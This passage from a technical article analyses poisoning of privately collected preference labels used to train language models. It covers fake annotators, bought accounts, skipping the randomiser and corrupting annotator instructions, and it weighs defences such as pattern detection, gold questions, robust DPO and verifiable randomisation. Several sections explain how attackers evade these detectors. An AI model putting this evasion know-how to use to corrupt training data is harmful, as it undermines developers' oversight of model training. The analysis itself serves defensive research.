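In a paid pool, then, C can be negative, so a collector can't rely on cost to deter anyone. The harder part for the attacker is keeping enough accounts open. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, three-quarters of the number in the example. An American who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun to ban far more people. Outlier said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. If Outlier closed each fake account halfway through its quota, the attacker would need twice as many accounts.

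The people in this trade want wages, and nothing in AlgorithmWatch's reporting suggests that they try to influence a model. Workers with several accounts may not intend to either, since some keep spare accounts in case a platform suspends one, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. Answering through several accounts still weakens the privacy guarantee, because a person who uses three can use up three times the privacy budget that the collector promised.

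### Vetted contractors

For specialised work, developers go to vendors that promise qualified people. An attacker would need 53 recruits or convincing false identities with the right degrees and skills. If the vendor really checks these qualifications, this is probably the hardest of the four pools to enter.

Vendors don't always do so. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation into a Scale AI programme meant to provide Google with experts. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that the company once put 800 spammers into his team. Some spammers came back through a VPN after being removed. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed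 spam before customers received the data.

Eight hundred spammers is fifteen times the 53 accounts in the example. Spammers who choose at random do less harm than attackers who all push the same way, because random choices cancel out on average. But a vendor that admits 800 people who can't do the work could also admit 53 capable attackers, who would be harder to notice because most of their answers could be good.

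These reports of spam end in April 2024, and vetting may have improved since. Demand has also grown, with Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rising from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion in April (The Next Web, 2026). A collector who buys labels from a vendor should ask how many applicants it rejected and how it confirmed the identities of the rest, because calling the workforce "expert" doesn't answer either question.

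| Pool | Size | What a newcomer has to show | Limit on labels | Evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product users | Up to everyone who uses the product | Usually an email address or phone number | Set by the developer | Experiments in which one user changed a model |
| Public comparison sites | More than 10 million monthly users on Arena | No proof of identity in the checks that Zhao and colleagues list | Arena invites unlimited votes; it had a daily limit per internet address in 2024 | A live test that passed the bot checks; simulated rigging |
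| Open crowd work | Hundreds of thousands of workers across platforms | On Outlier: photo ID, phone, tax and payment details | Set by the project | Trade in verified accounts; shared accounts |
| Vetted contractors | Set by the contract | Qualifications as well as identity, if the vendor checks them | Set by the project | Mass spam in a programme meant for experts |

### Insiders and compromised annotators

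An attacker can also corrupt real annotators, by bribing them or by infecting their computers with malware that changes their answers. In the pool of 1,000, corrupting 50 annotators gives the attacker a 5% share. That is three fewer than the number of fake accounts needed for the same share, because each corrupted annotator also replaces an honest one. Identity checks don't help, because these annotators use their real identities.

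An outside party may also decide many annotators' labels without their knowledge. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that workers teach each other to have AI models do their tasks. If a hundred annotators in the pool used the same model, it would produce a tenth of the labels. Anyone who could influence that model could reach a 5% share without recruiting anyone.

People who run the project can do more damage than people who label for it. Someone who can edit stored reports can change them after the randomiser has run, so each changed label has the full effect of output poisoning. An intruder at a vendor might gain the same access, and even established vendors have had intrusions. The Next Web mentions a supply-chain breach at Mercor that complicated the company's relationship with Meta.

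An attacker could also target the annotators' instructions. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI managed projects for large clients in public Google Docs. Business Insider read 85 of these documents, which included training data and confidential instruction manuals, and some were editable. Changing one line of a manual could make honest annotators prefer the wrong responses. They would still run the randomiser, so each label would have no more than its ordinary weight, but the attack could affect the whole project rather than 5% of it.

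The cost formula covers bribes if a stands for the price of one annotator's cooperation. It doesn't cover access to stored labels or instructions, where one successful attack can affect any number of labels. A collector has to assess that risk separately, by finding out who can change the stored labels and the instructions.

### Identity checks and anonymity

Local differential privacy hides a person's answer but not their participation, so checking someone's passport doesn't change the e^ε limit on each of their labels. Identity checks conflict instead with the additional privacy protections that collectors often promise. Apple, for example, receives its reports without an internet address or account identifier, so it can't tell whether two came from the same person.

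To cap labels per person, the collector must know how many labels each person has submitted. Once it can link a person's labels, it can also combine them, which leaves little privacy for views that affect every answer. If the labels arrive unlinked, the collector can't easily combine them, but it also can't enforce the cap.

The checks also create records of personal data. According to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the web, Outlier collects government ID, selfies, bank details, tax information and possibly biometric data. Outlier keeps the identity records for up to two years. Paid annotators must give some of these details anyway to be paid, but an ID check would be a large new demand on users who only click a thumbs-up.

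Some people would refuse an identity check, and others might answer differently. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that requiring a login could change how visitors use a comparison site once they no longer feel anonymous. The people who leave may be those with the most sensitive answers, whom the privacy noise was meant to reassure. Their departure also means an attacker needs fewer fake accounts to reach a given share. If a check halves the number of devices in a million-device survey, a 5% share takes 26,316 fake accounts instead of 52,632, so the check raises the attacker's total cost only if it more than doubles the price of an account.

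Requiring a verified identity instead of a phone number seems to make fake annotators much more expensive, judging by asking prices of $70 and $0.26 per account. But honest participants have to reveal who they are, while attackers can buy accounts verified with someone else's documents.

A collector can reduce the conflict by having a separate organisation check identities and give each person a random code, good for a fixed number of labels. The collector sees only the code. This works as long as the two don't share their records, although people could still sell their codes. The collector can still link labels submitted under the same code. Single-use codes would prevent this, but the collector could then no longer compare an annotator's labels with each other when looking for fakes.

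## Detecting fake annotators and limiting their effect

The maximal gain attack produces impossible results, such as negative shares or ten cities that together hold 270% of the population. A collector can start by correcting these. Cao and colleagues tested normalisation, which subtracts the smallest estimate from every estimate and then divides each result by the new total, so that all the shares are at least 0 and add up to 1.

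They also tested pattern detection, which discards groups of suspiciously similar reports before estimating anything. The table gives the attack's overall gain on the census data, with ten targets, ε = 1 and 5% fake users.

| Defence | kRR | OUE | OLH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| Normalisation | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Pattern detection | Not applicable | About 0 | 1.18 |
| Both | Not applicable | About 0 | 0.43 |

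Normalisation removes most of the gain, but the ten target cities still receive an extra 43% of the population (a gain of 0.43). Normalisation also distorts honest data. Under kRR at ε = 1, noise alone puts the lowest of the 102 estimates roughly two percentage points below zero. Normalisation adds two points to every city's estimate and then divides by about 3, so a city with 10% of the population comes out at about 4%.

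Normalisation treats every item the same way, so it never changes their order and cannot correct rankings or lists of favourites. It is also unsuitable for preference labels, because with only two items, subtracting the smaller share from both and rescaling turns a 51–49 split into 100–0.

A gentler method, Norm-Sub, sets negative estimates to zero and shifts the others by an equal amount until they add up to 1. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several repairs and found that requiring non-negative shares that add up to 1 recovered poisoned data better than the others. But *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (Liao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Norm-Sub can greatly amplify an attack on questions such as how many users are aged between 30 and 40. A fake user in these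 attacks had 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal user. A collector should therefore test a repair against a simulated attack before relying on it.

### Patterns in the reports

Under OUE, every maximal gain report has a 1 at each target. Cao and colleagues search for sets of items that are all 1 in unusually many reports, then discard the users who sent those reports. At ε = 1, the probability that an honest report has a 1 at each of ten given items is at most four in a million. Among the 410,000 users in the census test, one or two honest users would send such a report, compared with 20,500 fake ones.

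With fewer targets, the pattern is less distinctive. The method sets its cut-off by assuming that every honest user holds one of the items in the set. For two targets, the cut-off is about 57,400 reports, but honest and fake users together send only about 48,700 reports with ones at both targets, too few to reveal the attack. For three targets, the cut-off falls to about 16,000, and about 28,100 reports have ones at all three, enough to reveal it. In the experiments, detection likewise worked with three or more targets and failed with one or two. It also failed when no more than 0.1% of users were fake.

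Fake users can avoid detection by sending less similar reports. Under OLH with six or more targets, this happened by accident because the hash rules that fake users found covered different subsets of the targets, so few reports shared the full set. Under OUE, an attacker can do this deliberately by having each fake user leave out one target at random. With ten targets, the gain formula shows that this lowers the gain only from 1.58 to 1.37, and Cao and colleagues found that such reports escaped detection.

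Li and colleagues instead look at the number of ones in each report. That number varies between honest OUE reports, but the standard attack pads every fake report to exactly 27 ones. In the census example, about 55,000 reports would contain 27 ones, compared with an expected 36,000. Their method, Diffstats, looks for such excesses, then for items the suspicious reports share. It discards the group whose removal makes the remaining data look most like a set of honest reports.

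In most tests of the maximal gain attack, Diffstats had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for Cao and colleagues' method. A method scores 1 only if it catches every fake user and flags no honest ones. Diffstats also caught fake users who each supported only some of the targets. But Li and colleagues found that an attacker can evade it by varying the padding so that the number of ones follows the honest distribution, which removes the excess that Diffstats detects. The attacker loses almost nothing by doing this.

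For attacks like this, Li and colleagues developed a test that detects an attack without identifying the fake users. It adds up the estimates that are too large for noise alone to explain. If the total exceeds the number of users, someone has probably inflated the estimates. The test was right every time in almost all settings, and it also works for kRR. It becomes less reliable with few fake users, a large ε or a very long list. A collector who gets a warning can repeat the survey or try to repair the estimates.

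### Subtracting the attack

Sun, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LDPRecover*, try to repair the estimates without identifying anyone. If there are η fake users for every honest one, the estimated frequency of each item is a weighted average of an honest part and a fake part, so

honest = (1 + η) · estimated − η · fake.

The collector knows neither η nor the fake frequencies. Sun and colleagues set η to 0.2, well above the true value, which is 0.053 in most of their tests. They calculate the sum of the fake frequencies from the protocol, spread it over the items with positive estimates, and subtract it. They then adjust the results so that they are non-negative and add up to 1.

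On the census and San Francisco fire alarm data at ε = 0.5, this reduced the maximal gain attack's gain to nearly zero in most cases. Under another attack on the census data, the typical error per city fell from about 30 percentage points to 1.2, even with η set to 0.4.

The method can add error when there is no attack. On clean census data collected with OUE, it raised the typical error from 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, while the average city has only 1% of the population. The error after applying the method was nearly the same for all three protocols, which suggests that it comes from the method and not from the privacy noise. With kRR, whose estimates are noisier, the method slightly improved the estimates for the clean census data and greatly improved those for the fire data. A collector using OUE or OLH should therefore apply the method only after a test indicates an attack.

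Another method, LDPGuard, collects reports in two rounds to estimate the share of fake users and how they attack. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they doubted it was practical. If the same people answer in both rounds, they also have to split their privacy budget between the rounds.

These defences do worse when the attacker wants to change a ranking. A repair can bring two estimates much closer to the truth and still leave them in the wrong order. Zhan and colleagues found that pattern detection had limited effect on their greedy attack because the attack's reports change from one step to the next. LDPRecover reduced the attack's gain only slightly. It assumes that fake reports are spread evenly over the items they support, while the greedy attack concentrates them on the rivals closest to overtaking a target. Even when the collector knew which items the attacker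 was targeting, the repair undid only part of the damage.

### One bit has no pattern

None of these methods transfers well to preference labels. An OUE report of 102 bits can contain an unlikely combination, but a kRR report is a single item, and an honest user could have sent any item on the list. An honest user could also have sent either preference label, since randomised response at ε = 1 contradicts the sender's opinion 27% of the time, so neither label is suspicious by itself.

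Checking the total doesn't help much either, because the corrected shares for responses A and B always add up to 1. The test for inflated totals can raise an alarm only if one share exceeds 100%. In the contest where 60% of honest people prefer B, fake users who skip the randomiser at ε = 1 can tie the vote with 8.5% of the labels, but they would need 51% to push A's share above 100%.

LDPRecover has a similar problem. With a 5% fake share, B's estimated lead shrinks from 60–40 to about 54–46. Because both shares are positive, LDPRecover would divide the fake votes equally between A and B, and with η at 0.2 it would put B at 55%. A collector who knew the fake share and which response the attacker favoured could subtract the fake votes and get back to 60%, but a collector knows neither of these things.

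*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in surveys of social networks, where each person sends a noisy list of contacts. The collector can check a report's format but not whether it is honest. To find fake annotators, the collector has to compare many labels from the same account.

### Gold questions

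Labelling projects commonly mix in gold questions, whose right answers the collector already knows, and remove annotators who often get them wrong. Privacy noise makes this test much weaker. If an annotator answers a share a of the gold questions correctly, the share of correct reports is

1/2 + (a − 1/2)/c(ε).

At ε = 1, privacy noise shrinks the gap in scores between a careful annotator and one who clicks at random to 0.46 of its original size. The number of questions needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the collector needs about c(ε)² ≈ 4.7 times as many questions as without noise. The true multiple is somewhat higher because noise also makes a careful annotator's score less predictable.

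The table assumes that careful annotators are right 90% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of gold questions needed to reject at most 5% of careful annotators and accept at most 5% of random ones.

| Privacy budget per label | Careful annotator's score | Random annotator's score | c(ε)² | Gold questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90% | 50% | 1 | 11 |
| ε = 2 | 80% | 50% | 1.7 | 23 |
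| ε = 1 | 68% | 50% | 4.7 | 74 |
| ε = 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 17 | 280 |
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 400 | 6,800 |

At $35 an hour and five minutes per comparison, 74 gold questions cost about $216 per annotator, compared with $32 for 11. The collector can't avoid this cost by switching off the noise for gold questions, because the annotator's device would then reveal which questions are gold. The test is also impractical under a strict privacy budget per person, since each extra question leaves less of the budget for the others.

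Gold questions are better at detecting careless annotators than at detecting attackers. An attacker who wants to promote a tax app has no reason to get a question about photosynthesis wrong. But if she skips the randomiser on every question, her score may be implausibly high. At ε = 1, a perfect annotator who uses the randomiser would match only about 73% of the gold answers. A score of 90% on 74 questions is more than three standard deviations above that.

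To avoid this, she can run the randomiser on everything except the comparisons she wants to influence. She then passes the test and keeps her full weight on those comparisons. Gold questions about the sensitive topic itself would be more useful, but a collector can write them only where one answer is clearly right.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a comparison needs no right answer. Suppose the device adds fresh noise each time and the annotator's opinion doesn't change. Her two reports agree if the randomiser keeps both answers or flips both, which at ε = 1 has a probability of

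0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61.

Honest annotators therefore contradict themselves on 39% of repeats, while a fake annotator who always sends the attacker's preferred answer never does. An honest annotator has a 0.7% chance of getting through ten repeats without a contradiction, so about seven in a pool of 1,000 would look suspicious. With 20 repeats, probably none would.

Each repeat also weakens the honest annotator's privacy, since two reports at ε = 1 use a privacy budget of 2 on one opinion. If the device saves its first noisy answer and sends it again, the repeat loses no privacy, but then honest annotators never contradict themselves either, so the test can't tell them from fake ones.

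A fake annotator who knows about the test can imitate the noise. If she runs the randomiser on every label, the weight of each falls from 2.16 to 1, so the attacker needs more than twice as many labels for the same effect. She does better by sending the attacker's preferred answer whenever a comparison is new and reversing it on 39% of the repeats. Her labels on repeated comparisons then have an average weight of 1.31. If the collector repeats one comparison in ten, her average over all labels falls only from 2.16 to about 2.01. The collector could disguise the repeats by rewording the prompts or swapping the responses, but the disguise would have to work against software that compares texts.

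A collector might also estimate how many annotators are fake from the overall contradiction rate. If 5% of annotators are fake and never contradict themselves, the rate falls from 39.3% to 37.4%. But honest annotators sometimes change their minds between similar responses, and if they did so on one repeat in ten, the rate would rise enough to cancel out the drop.

Giving several annotators the same comparisons and checking how often they agree is harder to evade. At ε = 1, the reports of two honest people who share every opinion still agree only 61% of the time, while fake accounts that all push the same way agree every time on the comparisons they target. The attacker can hide this by making the accounts disagree, but some must then vote against the attacker's goal. This check leaves the collector with fewer distinct comparisons and requires knowing which labels come from the same account.

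### Training that allows for bad labels

If some fake annotators get through, the collector can still try to limit their effect during training. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced an early method of this kind, R³M. It gives each comparison i its own correction δᵢ, so that the model's probability for the recorded label becomes

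σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δᵢ).

A large δᵢ accounts for a label that contradicts the scores. Training penalizes each correction by λδᵢ, so most stay at zero. This caps each label's influence on the scores. With λ = 0.9, for instance, a label's influence stops growing once the model gives that label a probability below 10%.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that R³M can learn the true rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a constant 5% of the labels are fake, this condition fails, and collecting more labels does not shrink the corruption term in their error bound.

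In their tests, a version of R³M for DPO improved a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than ordinary DPO did. The R³M-trained model's answers beat the starting model's 64.1% of the time on dialogue, compared with 59.9% for DPO, and 62.1% of the time on summaries, compared with 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. R³M kept its advantage when the researchers flipped random labels. In simulated robot control, it performed poorly when they flipped the clearest quarter of the labels, reaching at most 26% of the performance possible with the true reward, slightly better than standard training.

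R³M assumes that few labels are bad, but at ε = 1 the privacy randomiser flips 27% of them even without an attacker. R³M cannot distinguish these flips from fake labels. A collector would have to combine it with a loss that accounts for the known noise, a combination Bukharin and colleagues did not test.

Yang and colleagues' robust version of DPO, from October 2026, instead assumes that the attacker can flip any K labels and that the collector knows K or an upper limit on it. The method removes the K comparisons whose two responses differ most in features, whether or not their labels were flipped, because a flip in those comparisons can shift the training gradient the most. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

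The table gives the KL divergence from the cleanly trained policy with 30% of labels flipped, so lower is better.

| Attack | Training without trimming | Remove top K | Reduce weight of top K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the labels with the largest feature differences | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Chooses flips to reach a target policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack flips exactly the comparisons that the defence removes, so 0.018 mostly comes from losing honest information. Against the second attack, trimming improved on the untrimmed version by only 9%. All three methods in that row also include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

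In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the honest information lost to trimming could outweigh the benefit. The guarantee fails if the collector sets K too low, and the theory covers only models whose features are fixed in advance.

The ranking doesn't depend on the labels, so privacy noise doesn't affect it. But the method does little against fake annotators who receive random comparisons. If they supply 5% of all labels, they still supply about 5% after trimming.

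No analysis of the reports can remove the extra exposure to output poisoning, so the collector has to change how the reports are produced.

### Making devices prove that they added noise

Verifiable randomisation requires a device to prove that it followed the randomiser. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2023 design by Song, Xu and Zhu that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

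For example, suppose a device is sending a preference label with e^ε = 3. It prepares four sealed labels in random order, three with its user's answer and one with the opposite answer. It then proves that the labels are split three to one, without revealing which answer has three. The collector picks one label at random and the device opens it. An honest answer arrives unchanged three times in four, as under ordinary randomised response. A fake user can choose which answer goes on three of the labels but can't put it on all four.

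This turns output poisoning into input poisoning, so the share of fake annotators needed to tie the 60–40 contest at ε = 1 rises from 8.5% to 16.7%.

The difference is much greater for long lists. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues on census data collected with kRR, the mean squared error under output poisoning ranged from 0.06 to 1.08. When the fake users ran the randomiser, the error ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0006, about the same as from privacy noise alone.

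The proofs don't weaken anyone's privacy, but they require extra computation and at least one more exchange of messages. The collector also has to deal with devices that drop out, because a fake device in the scheme above could refuse to open any label that goes against the attacker, leaving only favourable ones. The collector would need to close accounts that repeatedly fail to open their labels, and would lose some honest people with bad connections.

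### Caps, random tasks and puzzles

Capping the number of labels per account limits the influence of fake annotators, but a lower cap also requires more honest ones. In a project with 100,000 honest labels, lowering the cap from 100 to 10 raises the number of fake accounts needed for a 5% share of all labels from 53 to 527. It also means the collector must recruit and check 10,000 honest annotators instead of 1,000. If each check costs the collector about as much as an account costs the attacker, the lower cap adds far more to the collector's costs than to the attacker's.

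Assigning comparisons at random costs less and is probably the best first step, because it stops attackers from choosing which comparisons to corrupt. But it also stops annotators from sticking to subjects they know. A project that needs doctors to judge medical answers can still assign tasks at random among the doctors, but an attacker then needs to control a share of only that smaller group. Random assignment isn't possible where users write their own prompts.

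Cao and colleagues also considered making each device solve a puzzle before it can report. In their example, the device must find a string whose hash begins with 32 zeros, which takes about four billion attempts on average. A phone that tried ten million strings a second would need about seven minutes. An attacker with faster hardware would need much less time, so the puzzle would burden honest phone users more than the attacker.

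### Letting someone else add the noise

A collector can also take control of the randomiser away from annotators. Ordinary shuffling leaves them in control, because each device adds noise to its own report and encrypts it before an intermediary, the shuffler, mixes the reports and passes them on. Fake users can still skip the noise, as Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025) point out in *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data*.

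Shuffling helps indirectly, because hiding who sent each report lets the devices add less noise. Murakami and colleagues quote a formula for the combined protection. If 100,000 people answer the same question at ε = 4 on their devices, shuffling provides about ε = 0.4 against the collector, with δ at one in a million. A fake label then has a weight of 1.04, compared with about 5 if the devices provided ε = 0.4 by themselves. If the shuffler colludes with the collector, people have only the ε = 4 protection from their devices.

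Murakami and colleagues have the shuffler add the noise instead of users' devices. Devices send their true answers, encrypted so that the shuffler can't read them. The shuffler drops some at random, adds dummy answers and mixes the rest. Fake users can then only submit false answers. The protocol is designed for very long lists of possible answers. For a billion items, they estimate it would take about a day and 260 gigabits of communication, compared with three years and 100 terabits for an earlier version. A list of two answers doesn't need the techniques for handling long lists. Users must trust the shuffler and the collector not to collude, since together they could read everyone's true answers.

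Both kinds of shuffling work best when many people answer the same comparison. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, and each label has to arrive with its comparison, so a collector who assigned the comparisons would know who gave each label even after shuffling. To prevent this, the shuffler would have to assign the comparisons and keep the assignments secret.

Otherwise, the collector can let the annotation platform or the trainer add the noise. This needs no new cryptography, but whoever adds the noise can see the true labels.

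### Choosing among the defences

A private collection of preferences should start with random assignment and a cap on labels per account. The next step depends on whether annotators can trust a platform, trainer or shuffler to handle the noise. If they can't, verifiable randomisation is the only defence discussed here that removes the extra weight of fake reports while keeping the true answers on the annotators' devices. Screening and robust training can lower the remaining risk but can't replace these measures.

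| Defence | Works against | Doesn't work against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Inflated shares on long lists | Ranking attacks; any attack on two-way labels | Distorts honest estimates |
| Pattern detection | Similar OUE or OLH reports | Varied reports, kRR, single labels | Discards some honest reports |
| LDPRecover | Inflated shares on long lists | Most ranking attacks; close two-way contests | Can add large errors if there is no attack |
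| Gold questions | Careless annotators | Attackers who answer them honestly | About 74 questions per annotator at ε = 1, each using privacy budget |
| Repeated questions | Fake users who never vary their answers | Fake users who recognise repeats | Twice the privacy budget on repeated comparisons |
| Robust training | Flips concentrated on influential comparisons | Fake labels spread evenly | Removes or weakens useful honest labels |
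| Label caps | A few accounts that label a great deal | Many accounts | More annotators to recruit and check; labels linked to accounts |
| Random assignment | Attackers who pick their comparisons | Attackers who do a large share of the work | Annotators can't choose subjects; no user-written prompts |
| Verifiable randomisation | Skipping the randomiser | Lying | Extra computation and messages; some dropouts |
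| Noise added by a shuffler | Skipping the randomiser | Lying | Trust that the shuffler and collector won't collude |
| Noise added by a platform or trainer | Skipping the randomiser | Lying | Trust in whoever sees the true labels |
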